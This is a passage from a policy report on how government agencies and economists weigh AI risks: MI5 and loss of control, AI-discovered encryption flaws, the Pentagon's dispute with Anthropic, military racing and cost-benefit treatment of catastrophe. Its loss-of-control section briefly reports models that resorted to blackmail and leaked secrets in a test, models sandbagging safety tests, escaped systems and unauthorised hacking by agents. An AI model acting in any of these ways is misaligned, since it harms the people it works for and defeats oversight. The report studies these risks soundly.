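MI5 committed itself to very little. McCallum said the public would expect MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the AI Security Institute to be thinking deeply about the subject, and ended with "We're on the case." He did not announce a team, budget or deadline, or ask for new powers. The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025) reported that British spies had begun work on rogue AI, which made the work sound more advanced than McCallum had. Holden (2025) reported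 more cautiously for Reuters that such systems could one day pose a security threat.

The speech also gave no probability or date, so it was not a threat assessment by PHIA's standards. It shows that the head of MI5 thought loss of control serious enough to mention in public, but not how likely the agency thinks it is.

Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, quoted the warning in a question for a House of Lords debate in January 2026, and the House of Lords Library prepared a briefing that explained how people might lose control of AI. In *active* loss of control, an AI system works against the people supervising it. Someone might have designed it to do so, perhaps to protect it from interference, or its developers might have given it a badly specified goal. In one test, researchers gave AI models harmless business goals in an imaginary company, and some of the models resorted to blackmail and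 leaked secrets. A model might also deliberately do badly in safety tests, so that its developers underestimate what it can do.

In *passive* loss of control, people stop supervising the AI properly, even though it does nothing to resist. Its decisions may be too fast or complicated to follow, or staff may trust it too much. Competition can also push an organisation to automate more than it can oversee. Intelligence agencies face this risk themselves. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported that the CIA's deputy director expected AI "co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic systems within two years. An analyst who has to approve 200 machine-written summaries a day may have only formal control over them.

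MI5 is well equipped to deal with someone who deliberately builds a dangerous system, because that person is an adversary whom officers can watch and police can arrest. It has fewer obvious tools for dealing with a system that a respectable company has trained badly. Its investigators might be able to trace payments for a runaway system's computers, or find people the system had tricked into helping, but they would probably need the developer to tell them what had happened.

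Many of the remedies in the Lords briefing therefore involve companies. RAND, a research organisation that the government had asked to study such emergencies, recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on the signs that it is happening, that developers prepare ways to contain it quickly, and that governments consider compulsory reporting. The Center for AI Safety, an American charity, proposed making cloud companies liable for escaped systems running on their machines. This would give the companies a reason to look for such systems.

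According to the House of Lords Library, experts agreed at the end of 2025 that AI systems could not yet undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, this would become a serious danger. The AI Security Institute had found that some of the abilities they would need to do so were improving. Within a year, AI agents had carried out the unauthorised hacking that prompted the FTC's investigation. Nobody lost control permanently in those cases, but they make McCallum's caution about film plots look less necessary than when he spoke.

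The closest American parallel is Gabbard's remark in March 2026 about machines that might act on their own against Americans' interests. The written assessment raises a narrower concern about autonomy in weapons and intelligence tools, and calls for engineers to reduce the risks before those tools are widely used.

### Urgent action without an immediate threat

On 2 December 2026 American officials announced that several AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The officials said these did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks, urged the people who run them to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported both announcements.

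Much of the encryption on the internet depends on calculations that are easy to do and extremely hard to reverse. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two huge prime numbers, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could, so governments have been preparing new forms of encryption. In March, American intelligence analysts discussed the danger to encryption only in connection with quantum computers, which no country had yet built at the necessary scale, but nine months later they also had to consider weaknesses that AI had found.

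Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA wanted to upgrade encryption quickly because adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. By the cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule, some secrets will come out too soon if the years the data must stay secret plus the years it will take to replace the encryption exceed the years until someone can break the old system.

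Suppose a government must keep its informants' names secret for 25 years and needs five years to change its encryption. A message sent just before the change must stay secret until year 30. If an adversary copies that message and learns to break the old encryption in year 20, it can read the message ten years too early, and no later upgrade can protect the copy. The government should therefore start changing its encryption now, even if its analysts are certain that nobody will be able to break it for another 20 years.

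The NSA's programme for moving national security systems to quantum-resistant encryption also had a milestone approaching on 1 January 2027. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that researchers expected attacks to improve and that the NSA wanted its networks to have "crypto-agility", the ability to replace one encryption method with another quickly.

Agility matters because AI may also find weaknesses in the replacements, and an organisation that switches once and then neglects its encryption might have to start again. Two of the main American standards rely on certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, being hard to solve. On 30 November Anthropic published a new attack, found by an AI model, on some lattice problems. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in its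 *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack did not break those standards, and advised governments to continue the move.

Outsiders could not check the discoveries that had prompted the government's warning. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) announced on 5 December that each company had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The secrecy is easy to justify because publishing the details would have helped attackers, but businesses had to take the warning largely on trust. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reported that Britain's NCSC had confirmed, after a briefing from American officials, that the discovery was new and valid.

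The officials did not ask for emergency powers or restrictions on AI research, and they told the public that there was no immediate danger. In 2024 the White House estimated that replacing encryption in federal systems, excluding national security systems, would cost about US$7.1 billion over a decade. Much of that spending was already necessary because of quantum computers, so acting on the AI discoveries mainly adds the cost of doing the work sooner.

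### Criticism of the agencies

Critics have long suspected intelligence agencies of exaggerating threats, because an agency that frightens ministers is more likely to get money and powers. The best-known British failure concerned the government's 2002 dossier on Iraq's supposed chemical and biological weapons. An official review by Lord Butler later found that the dossier had not made clear how limited the intelligence was. The government created the PHIA post the year after his report.

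PHIA's standards are the agencies' main answer to this criticism. They require analysts to resist political pressure, state their uncertainty and consider what would prove them wrong. But these internal rules do little for the public if the published version leaves out the uncertainty. The NCSC's forecast to 2027 is much more careful than the Iraq dossier, but its readers cannot see how confident the analysts were in each judgement.

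Some evidence suggests that analysts do not routinely exaggerate. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes compared 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts with what actually happened. The forecasts were accurate on the whole, and the analysts tended to be underconfident. Those forecasts were about politics and conflict, where analysts have long experience, so the result may not apply to AI, which changes every few months. Canada's cyber agency also played down one danger from AI, judging before the 2025 general election that AI-enabled interference was very unlikely to fundamentally undermine the integrity of the vote.

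Others accuse the agencies of not being alarmed enough. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argued that American analysts had understated cyber threats and would leave policymakers unprepared. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, noted that the analysts did not mention Volt Typhoon or Salt Typhoon, two major Chinese hacking campaigns. She also observed that the administration was cutting research funding while its intelligence agencies called technological leadership central to national security.

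The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. Auditors and parliamentary committees can examine some classified work, but ordinary readers cannot. In the same speech, McCallum discussed how judges had criticised MI5 after it gave false evidence in a case about one of its agents. He accepted that MI5 had fallen short, and said that a secret agency had a particular duty to be accurate because the public could not see its best work. His candour is welcome, but the case shows why outsiders hesitate to accept an agency's word without evidence.

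Civil liberties groups and others also worry about how governments use threat assessments. Duley (2026), who runs a company that advises households on policy risk, argued in *2026 Annual Threat Assessment* that governments could use warnings about AI and cyberattacks to justify lasting surveillance and identity checks. He pointed to the laws and data collection that followed the attacks of September 2001, and said people should ask whether new measures have an end date and remain proportionate.

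The agencies' usual reply is that they advise and ministers decide. Discussing China, McCallum said it was for the government to decide how to balance risks and opportunities, with expert security advice. This division of labour is fair if someone else supplies the analysis that the agencies leave out. The American assessment's section on AI covers targeting in war, advanced chips and competition with China, but it does not mention unemployment or privacy, so a minister who relied on it alone would not know that either was at stake.

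## Defence ministries: falling behind, unreliable weapons and dependence on suppliers

Defence ministries are security agencies, like MI5, but they also buy AI and plan to use it in war. Their leaders worry mostly about getting it too late, and on that point they sound more like Australia's Productivity Commission than the head of MI5.

Economic and security agencies disagree about what a country loses by waiting. A firm that adopts AI a year late gives up a year of extra output, but it can still catch up, and it need not care much whether firms in Japan adopted it first. Military advantage is relative, so if two rival armies both double the speed at which they find targets, neither gains on the other, and both have less time to notice a mistake. But an army that is a year late may lose a war fought in that year. A defence ministry therefore has a stronger reason to hurry than a productivity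 body does, though the world gains less when it hurries.

### The American strategy

In January 2026, U.S. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth set out plans for an "AI-first" force in the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. He describes military AI as a race, and seven projects are meant to set the pace. One will develop AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Another is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years, and a third gives the department's three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial AI models.

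Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. Officials who refuse a request for data from the Pentagon's AI office have seven days to justify the refusal, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, has argued that the Pentagon used too little AI in the past.

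Hegseth's main judgement about risk is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do reliably what the people responsible for it intend. He does not estimate either risk, whereas the Productivity Commission's A$116 billion came from a formula that critics could check. He also does not explain whether he means a model that wastes a few hours of a staff officer's time or one that picks the wrong building to bomb, and the balance of risks is surely different in the two cases.

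Hegseth mentions testing mainly as an obstacle. He lists test and evaluation as "blockers", along with contracting and hiring, and a monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that is not in statute. Some important American limits on autonomous weapons are not in statute, only in departmental policy. A 2012 directive, which the Pentagon revised in 2023, requires designers to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons. On a plain reading, the board could waive those reviews, although Hegseth does not mention the directive. Congress can still impose its own limits, and Courtney points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the defence act for 2026 contains binding provisions.

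The Pentagon still tests AI models. Court records from its dispute with Anthropic describe security tests and independent evaluations of each new Claude model before anyone may use it in operations. But a 30-day target leaves testers little time to find a fault that appears only in unusual conditions, such as a sandstorm or a jammed signal.

The public text of Hegseth's strategy also omits several dangers that other security officials discuss, including the theft of model weights, data poisoning and escalation. In data poisoning, an enemy slips false examples into the data a model learns from, so that the model might mistake a rocket launcher for a bus. Escalation could happen if two automated systems reacted to each other faster than any officer could intervene, turning a small clash into a large one. The strategy has a classified annex, which may cover some of these dangers.

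American policy had been more cautious in October 2024, when President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. Biden also wanted the armed forces to adopt AI quickly and warned of losing ground to rivals. But a framework published with the memorandum forbade some uses, such as removing humans from decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. It required testing and risk assessments for other high-impact uses. The memorandum also directed intelligence agencies to help protect American developers from theft.

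In January 2025 President Trump made American "dominance" in AI the goal of policy and ordered a review of what officials had done under Biden's main executive order on AI. The AI Action Plan followed that July. Hegseth based his strategy on Trump's order and the plan, and told officials to bring all the Pentagon's existing AI guidance into line with it. He did not mention the 2024 memorandum.

### British haste and British safeguards

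British defence leaders are in nearly as much of a hurry. In June 2026 the Defence Secretary and senior colleagues wrote to their staff about the importance of adopting AI faster than Britain's adversaries. Their letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2026), says AI capabilities are doubling every four months. At that rate, a model chosen at the start of a three-year purchase would be nine doublings behind the newest one by delivery.

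The head of the armed forces made a similar case that month in the *Chief of Defence Staff speech at London Tech Week* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2026). He recalled two Army officers who said in 2003 that they preferred paper notebooks to digital ones because a paper notebook with a bullet in it was still a notebook, and he wondered where those officers were now.

Armies can lose people by trusting a new system too soon as well as by adopting it too late. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning RAF Tornado as an enemy missile. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen.

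Britain has kept a separate set of safeguards. The UK Ministry of Defence describes JSP 936, its 2024 policy on "dependable" AI, as its principal framework for safe and responsible adoption. Each major organisation in the ministry now has a senior officer who oversees compliance with the ministry's ethical principles, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*.

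Those principles, like the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, date from 2022. They require AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure, so a system that an enemy could easily corrupt with poisoned data would not meet them. Ministers ruled out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but they did not rule out all use of AI in weapons. They also promised that humans would keep political control of nuclear weapons.

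The phrase "context-appropriate" gives commanders a lot of discretion over how much human involvement to require. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has to fire within seconds, so human involvement may be limited to switching it on. An officer usually has time to look at the evidence before a strike on a building and call it off.

British critics have complained more about the pace than about the safeguards. A parliamentary report warned that Britain was not moving fast enough on military AI, according to Forces News' *Britain to pursue ethical approach with deployment of AI on the battlefield*. The American think tank CSIS accepts that purchasing is faster, but argues in *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (CSIS, 2026) that the reforms do not deal with what is unusual about AI. It wants the ministry to become an "intelligent customer" and to develop a market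 of trusted suppliers and independent checkers. A ministry that cannot judge a model for itself has to rely on the seller's account of what the model can safely do.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

In the United States, dependence on a supplier led to a lawsuit. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to US$200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's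 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote the current rules. For example, an agency might lawfully buy a few records about someone, and AI could combine millions of such records into a profile of every citizen. Amodei thought the law had a gap, whereas the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" rested on the assumption that existing law already set the right limits.

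The Pentagon objected to a private company having a veto over military operations. Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. No commander would want to make that call during a missile attack. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

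On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon shut out a supplier it considers a danger to its systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods needed for national defence.

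Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence. Within days, agencies including NASA and the Treasury began cutting off Claude. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

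Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, as explained in Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and denied it a fair process. The law before her concerns the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a system. Michael had warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but undisputed evidence showed that the company could not reach the model once the military had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

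Four weeks later the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a disagreement about an operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. He held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

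The courts took different views of some of the same events. Lin noted that when Claude refused requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. She also noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that he had no objection to how it had used Claude in the operation. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the appeals court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, arguing that Congress's wording suggested the law was aimed at other threats.

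In October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it probably would, because since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases.

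### Which risk the Pentagon ranked higher

Hegseth treated the loss of military freedom of action as a greater danger than an unreliable model killing the wrong people. He had done the same in January, when he ordered an "any lawful use" clause for every Pentagon contract to buy AI. A serious democratic argument for this ranking is that elected leaders and the officials they appoint answer to the public for how a country fights, and Amodei does not. A supplier's red lines might also be mistaken or serve its commercial interests.

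That argument justifies buying from someone else, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do. It does not explain why a company that makes office software for the military should have to stop using Claude to answer its own customers. The appeals court refused Anthropic's request for an early suspension of the ban. It weighed the risk of financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

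The government's other actions suggest that it wanted Anthropic's technology more than it feared it. Hegseth had threatened to compel the company to supply Claude, which would have meant treating the model as essential. According to news reports that Lin cited, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April. The rest of the department was removing Anthropic's older models at the time.

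The judges who sided with the Pentagon also relied on Claude's unpredictability, which partly supports Anthropic's position. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a reason to be wary of a supplier, but Amodei gave the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons, and it applies just as much to any rival model the Pentagon buys instead.

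### What Washington and Beijing agreed about human control

Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November 2026. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent applied the rule to "any military decisions" at one point and to a "major military operation" at another. A drone that chose and destroyed a single truck by itself would break the first version but probably not the second.

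At the White House in September, Xi had called for AI to stay "under human control", while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen agreement will work. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

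Any rule of this kind would need to define human involvement. A weapon might wait for an officer to approve each target, or it might fire by itself unless someone stops it. An officer with five seconds for each decision will mostly approve whatever the machine recommends. The Patriot crew had formal control of their missiles but still shot down the Tornado. Inspectors would also struggle to enforce such a rule, because they cannot check by satellite whether a drone's software waits for permission, as they can count missile silos, and a programmer could change the software overnight.

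Human control can prevent a catastrophe when someone has time to think. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles and correctly reported a false alarm.

### Does racing create the danger?

Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and the contest with China. He called American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. Critics of this approach think racing creates much of the danger it is meant to prevent, because each side skips precautions for fear that the other will.

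Suppose two rival states each have a new weapon with a 10% chance of causing a serious accident, and a year of testing would cut that to 2%. If both states test, the chance of at least one accident is about 4%. If neither does, it is 19%, and neither state gains an advantage over the other. Both would be better off if they both tested, but each fears falling behind if it tests and the other doesn't.

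Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed a more general version in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which several teams compete to build a powerful AI and can go faster by neglecting safety. They found that more teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger. Better information about rivals' progress can also increase it, since a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to neglect safety to catch up.

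Fear of a rival can also be based on a mistake. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles, when the United States was ahead. The American build-up in the following years gave the Soviet Union a reason to build more.

Defence officials reply that restraint by one side alone does not help. If the United States slowed down, China could carry on, leaving a stronger rival with equally dangerous weapons. The example with two states partly supports them. If only one state tests its weapon, the chance of an accident still falls from 19% to about 12%, but that state loses a year. If the other state would use that year to attack or coerce it, the harm could far outweigh the benefit.

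This reply is strongest against proposals to give up a useful weapon, or to stop developing better models, without a verifiable promise from the other side. It is weaker against calls for testing. The country that fields a faulty weapon is often the first to suffer from it, so it has reason to test even if its rival does not. A country in the lead also has some time to spare. If Bessent was right to put the American lead over China at three to six months, the Pentagon could spend two months testing each new model, twice as long as Hegseth's target allows, and still expect to have it before China had one as good.

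## How cost-benefit analysis handles a small chance of catastrophe

Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon that moving too slowly with AI was riskier than using imperfect systems, but he put no figure on either risk. Economists' standard method for such comparisons is cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a policy's expected gains and losses in money to judge whether it is worthwhile. A safeguard against disaster passes if the reduction in the disaster's probability, multiplied by the loss the disaster would cause, exceeds the safeguard's cost.

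A cost-benefit test has no built-in bias against rare events. A one-in-a-million chance of losing A$1 trillion counts the same as a one-in-ten chance of losing A$10 million, because the expected loss is A$1 million in both cases.

### The break-even probability

Suppose Australia required developers to test frontier models before release, and the rule cost A$1.16 billion a year, or 1% of the A$116 billion that the Productivity Commission expects AI to add to the economy annually. Suppose also that the disaster that ministers fear would kill one Australian in a thousand, or about 28,000 people. By comparison, Covid-19 killed roughly 20,000 Australians in its first five years.

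Officials price deaths using the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay A$59 for a measure expected to save one of them, the group values a statistical life at A$5.9 million. Australia's current figure is A$5.87 million, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Value of statistical life* (2026). The Office, which advises departments on how to appraise policies, reached this figure by raising a 2007 estimate of A$3.5 million in line with wages.

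At that price, 28,000 deaths cost A$164 billion. The testing rule breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of the disaster by 0.7 percentage points, or about one in 142. If the estimated yearly chance is already lower than that, the rule costs more than it saves, even if it prevents every such disaster.

A disaster that killed all 28 million Australians would cost A$164 trillion, so the break-even point is a thousand times lower.

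| Disaster | Loss at the official value | Yearly cut in probability that justifies A$1.16 billion | Yearly cut that justifies A$116 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills one Australian in 1,000 | A$164 billion | 1 in 142 | 71 in 100 |
| Kills every Australian | A$164 trillion | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1,400 |

The value the Australian government places on a life implies that Australia should give up the whole forecast gain from AI if doing so would cut the yearly chance of everyone dying by one in 1,400.

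The A$164 trillion is about 60 times Australia's annual output, more than anyone could pay. But the safeguard would slightly reduce each person's risk of death rather than save people from certain death, and the value of a statistical life is based on what people would pay for such small reductions. The bigger weakness is that the estimate comes from research on ordinary hazards, and the Office acknowledges that people may value some kinds of risk differently. They might pay more to prevent the end of their society than to prevent the same number of deaths in separate car crashes.

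Nobody can measure how much the testing rule would reduce the probability of catastrophe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median specialist said 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. Spread evenly over the period, these are yearly chances of about one in 2,600 and one in 20,000. To pass a cost-benefit test, the rule would have to remove about a fiftieth of the risk on the specialist's estimate and a seventh on the superforecaster's. If the yearly chance were one in a million, the rule would fail the test even if it removed all of the risk.

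An Australian rule might also achieve little by itself, since most frontier developers are abroad and could release an untested model elsewhere. The dollar value placed on a life and the cost of the rule are uncertain too, but estimates of them rarely differ by a factor of a hundred.

### How catastrophes drop out of official analysis

An analyst can leave a catastrophe out of scope, as the Council of Economic Advisers did when it set aside artificial general intelligence. Counting only one country's residents can also leave out most of the harm. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising spending and regulation, defines social value as value to people living in the United Kingdom. The death of everyone on Earth would therefore count as about 70 million deaths, less than 1% of the true number. If every country counted only its own residents,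 a safeguard that protected them all could fail each country's cost-benefit test even though the world would gain from it.

Cost-benefit analysis can also miss a catastrophe when officials assess each use of AI separately. The Productivity Commission wants each review to consider the additional risk that AI creates in a specific use. Suppose a dangerous model could cause a disaster through any of fifty uses, from managing power grids to designing proteins. Testing the model once, before release, would reduce all fifty risks. But if fifty agencies each assessed the test separately, each would count its full cost and only a fiftieth of its benefit.

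Officials may also demand numbers that nobody has. The steps in the Office of Impact Analysis' *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2023) include predicting a regulation's effects over its life and putting a dollar value on them. This works for the example in the Office's note on the value of life, where a workplace rule prevents one death in its first year, two in its second and three in each of the next seven. The rule costs industry A$24 million and produces a net benefit of A$85.7 million. Nobody can make a similar year-by-year forecast for loss of control, so the harm may be described in the text but left out of the total, which includes the compliance cost.

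In the British manual, HM Treasury tells officials to consider "tail risks", rare outcomes with extreme costs, such as a pandemic. It warns that common summaries of uncertainty often miss them. One such summary is the P90 value, the cost that only one in ten similar projects exceeds. A department that budgets to the P90 value ignores the worst tenth of outcomes, which would include any catastrophe.

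The Treasury also admits that estimating probabilities is "often challenging and subjective". It asks officials to calculate switching values, which show how far an assumption would have to change before a proposal stopped being worth the money. The one-in-142,000 figure in the Australian example is a switching value. Officials may recommend a proposal whose costs exceed its measured benefits if it has other important benefits that they cannot price.

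The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to regulatory analysis, tells American agencies to carry out a "threshold" analysis when benefits they cannot quantify may be important. Homeland security officials have used this approach for counter-terrorism rules, asking how much a rule would have to reduce the chance of an attack to repay its cost. The Biden administration rewrote the circular in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to restore the 2003 text.

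The order that restored Circular A-4 also required agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they proposed a new one, and it limited the total cost of new rules. Because that limit applies regardless of benefits, it could block a safeguard whose benefits far exceed its costs.

### Catastrophe as a reason to discount the future

Governments give less weight to benefits that arrive later, and the discount rate sets how quickly that weight falls. At 3.5% a year, £1,000 of benefits in five years' time counts as £842 today.

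HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) explains how Britain arrived at a discount rate of 3.5%, the rate in force when the guidance appeared in February. The rate is the sum of three terms, δ + L + μg. The first, δ, is the preference for having things now rather than later. L is an allowance for catastrophic risk. The last term, μg, reflects the expectation that people will be richer in future, so an extra pound will do less for them. It multiplies expected growth in consumption, g, by μ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more.

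| Part of the rate | Value |
|---|---|
| Impatience (δ) | 0.5% |
| Catastrophic risk (L) | 1.0% |
| Growing wealth (μ × g, or 1.0 × 2.0%) | 2.0% |
| Discount rate | 3.5% |

The allowance for catastrophe makes sense for a bridge, because a disaster may destroy the bridge or the town it serves before the benefits promised for 2056 arrive. Officials should therefore count those benefits at less than their full value. A benefit of £1 billion in year 30 counts as £356 million at the 3.5% discount rate, but would count as £477 million without the 1% allowance.

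The same reasoning fails when the project is meant to prevent the catastrophe. A high chance of disaster should make prevention more valuable, but in this formula it raises the discount rate and makes future benefits look smaller. The catastrophe allowance is a larger share of the rate for lives than for money. Because an extra year of life does not lose value as people grow richer, the Treasury dropped the wealth term for health and used a rate of 1.5%, two-thirds of which was the catastrophe allowance. At that rate, a hundred lives saved 30 years from now counted as 64, whereas discounting for impatience alone would have given 86.

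In June 2026, Freeman and Groom (2026), two economists whom the Treasury had asked to review the rate, noted in *Green Book Discount Rate Review* that the 1% allowance was assumed to mix existential risk, ordinary mortality and the chance that a project would become obsolete. The guidance had never specified how much of each it contained. The 1% does not mean that the Treasury expected Britain to face a one-in-100 chance of destruction every year. At that rate, the chance of destruction within a century would be 63%, and prevention would dominate public spending.

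Freeman and Groom recommended a new calculation that subtracts 0.5 percentage points from the basic rate to account for rare disasters. People who may become much poorer have a reason to save, because an extra pound will be worth more to them in a crisis. With lower expected growth of 1.5% and a μ of 1.25, the formula gives 0.5% + 1.875% − 0.5%, or 1.875%. Freeman and Groom rounded this to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and practice in other countries.

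They then added 1% for most projects, for a total of 3%, reasoning that a road or railway brings the most benefit when the economy is already doing well. They recommended subtracting 0.5% instead, for a total of 1.5%, for projects that bring benefits mainly when society is in trouble. Their examples of this "social insurance" include pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. A benefit of £1 billion in 30 years would count as £640 million for social insurance, compared with £412 million for an ordinary project. A safeguard against an AI catastrophe would fit their definition well, though departments would need the Treasury's consent to use the lower rate.

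The Treasury announced a cut to the rate in September as part of plans to increase investment, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). Its motive had little to do with disasters. The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed in the October Budget that the main rate would fall to 3%. The University of York (2026) reported that ministers had accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

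Other governments discount more steeply. The restored American circular uses rates of 3% and 7%. The Australian workplace example also uses 7%, and applies it to lives as well as compliance costs. If officials used that rate over a longer period, a hundred lives saved 30 years from now would count as 13 saved today.

The discount rate matters little, however, to someone who expects an AI disaster soon. Even at 7% a year, a loss five years away keeps 71% of its value, but an analysis that leaves out the disaster gives it no value at any discount rate. Discounting matters much more to people who want governments to consider the generations who would never be born after human extinction, since it reduces those generations' interests almost to nothing.

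### Weitzman and Nordhaus on unlimited losses

Some economists have asked whether the method works for catastrophes even when officials apply it carefully. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman argued that under some conditions the expected loss has no limit, a result he called the dismal theorem.

A hypothetical risk carries a one-in-10 chance of losing A$1 billion, a one-in-20 chance of losing A$2 billion, a one-in-40 chance of losing A$4 billion, and so on without end. Each possibility adds A$100 million to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed because the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get worse.

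Weitzman thought fat tails were a natural result of ignorance. Analysts have to estimate how variable the climate is from limited data, and if they allow for the possibility that they have badly underestimated it, extreme outcomes become more likely in their calculations. He also used a common assumption about wellbeing, that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach having nothing. Together, these implied that society should be willing to give up almost everything today for a little certain consumption in the future.

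Weitzman concluded that, in practice, someone has to cap the worst possible loss, and that the results may then depend mostly on where the cap is set. An economist who reports a precise answer has often chosen a cap without drawing attention to it.

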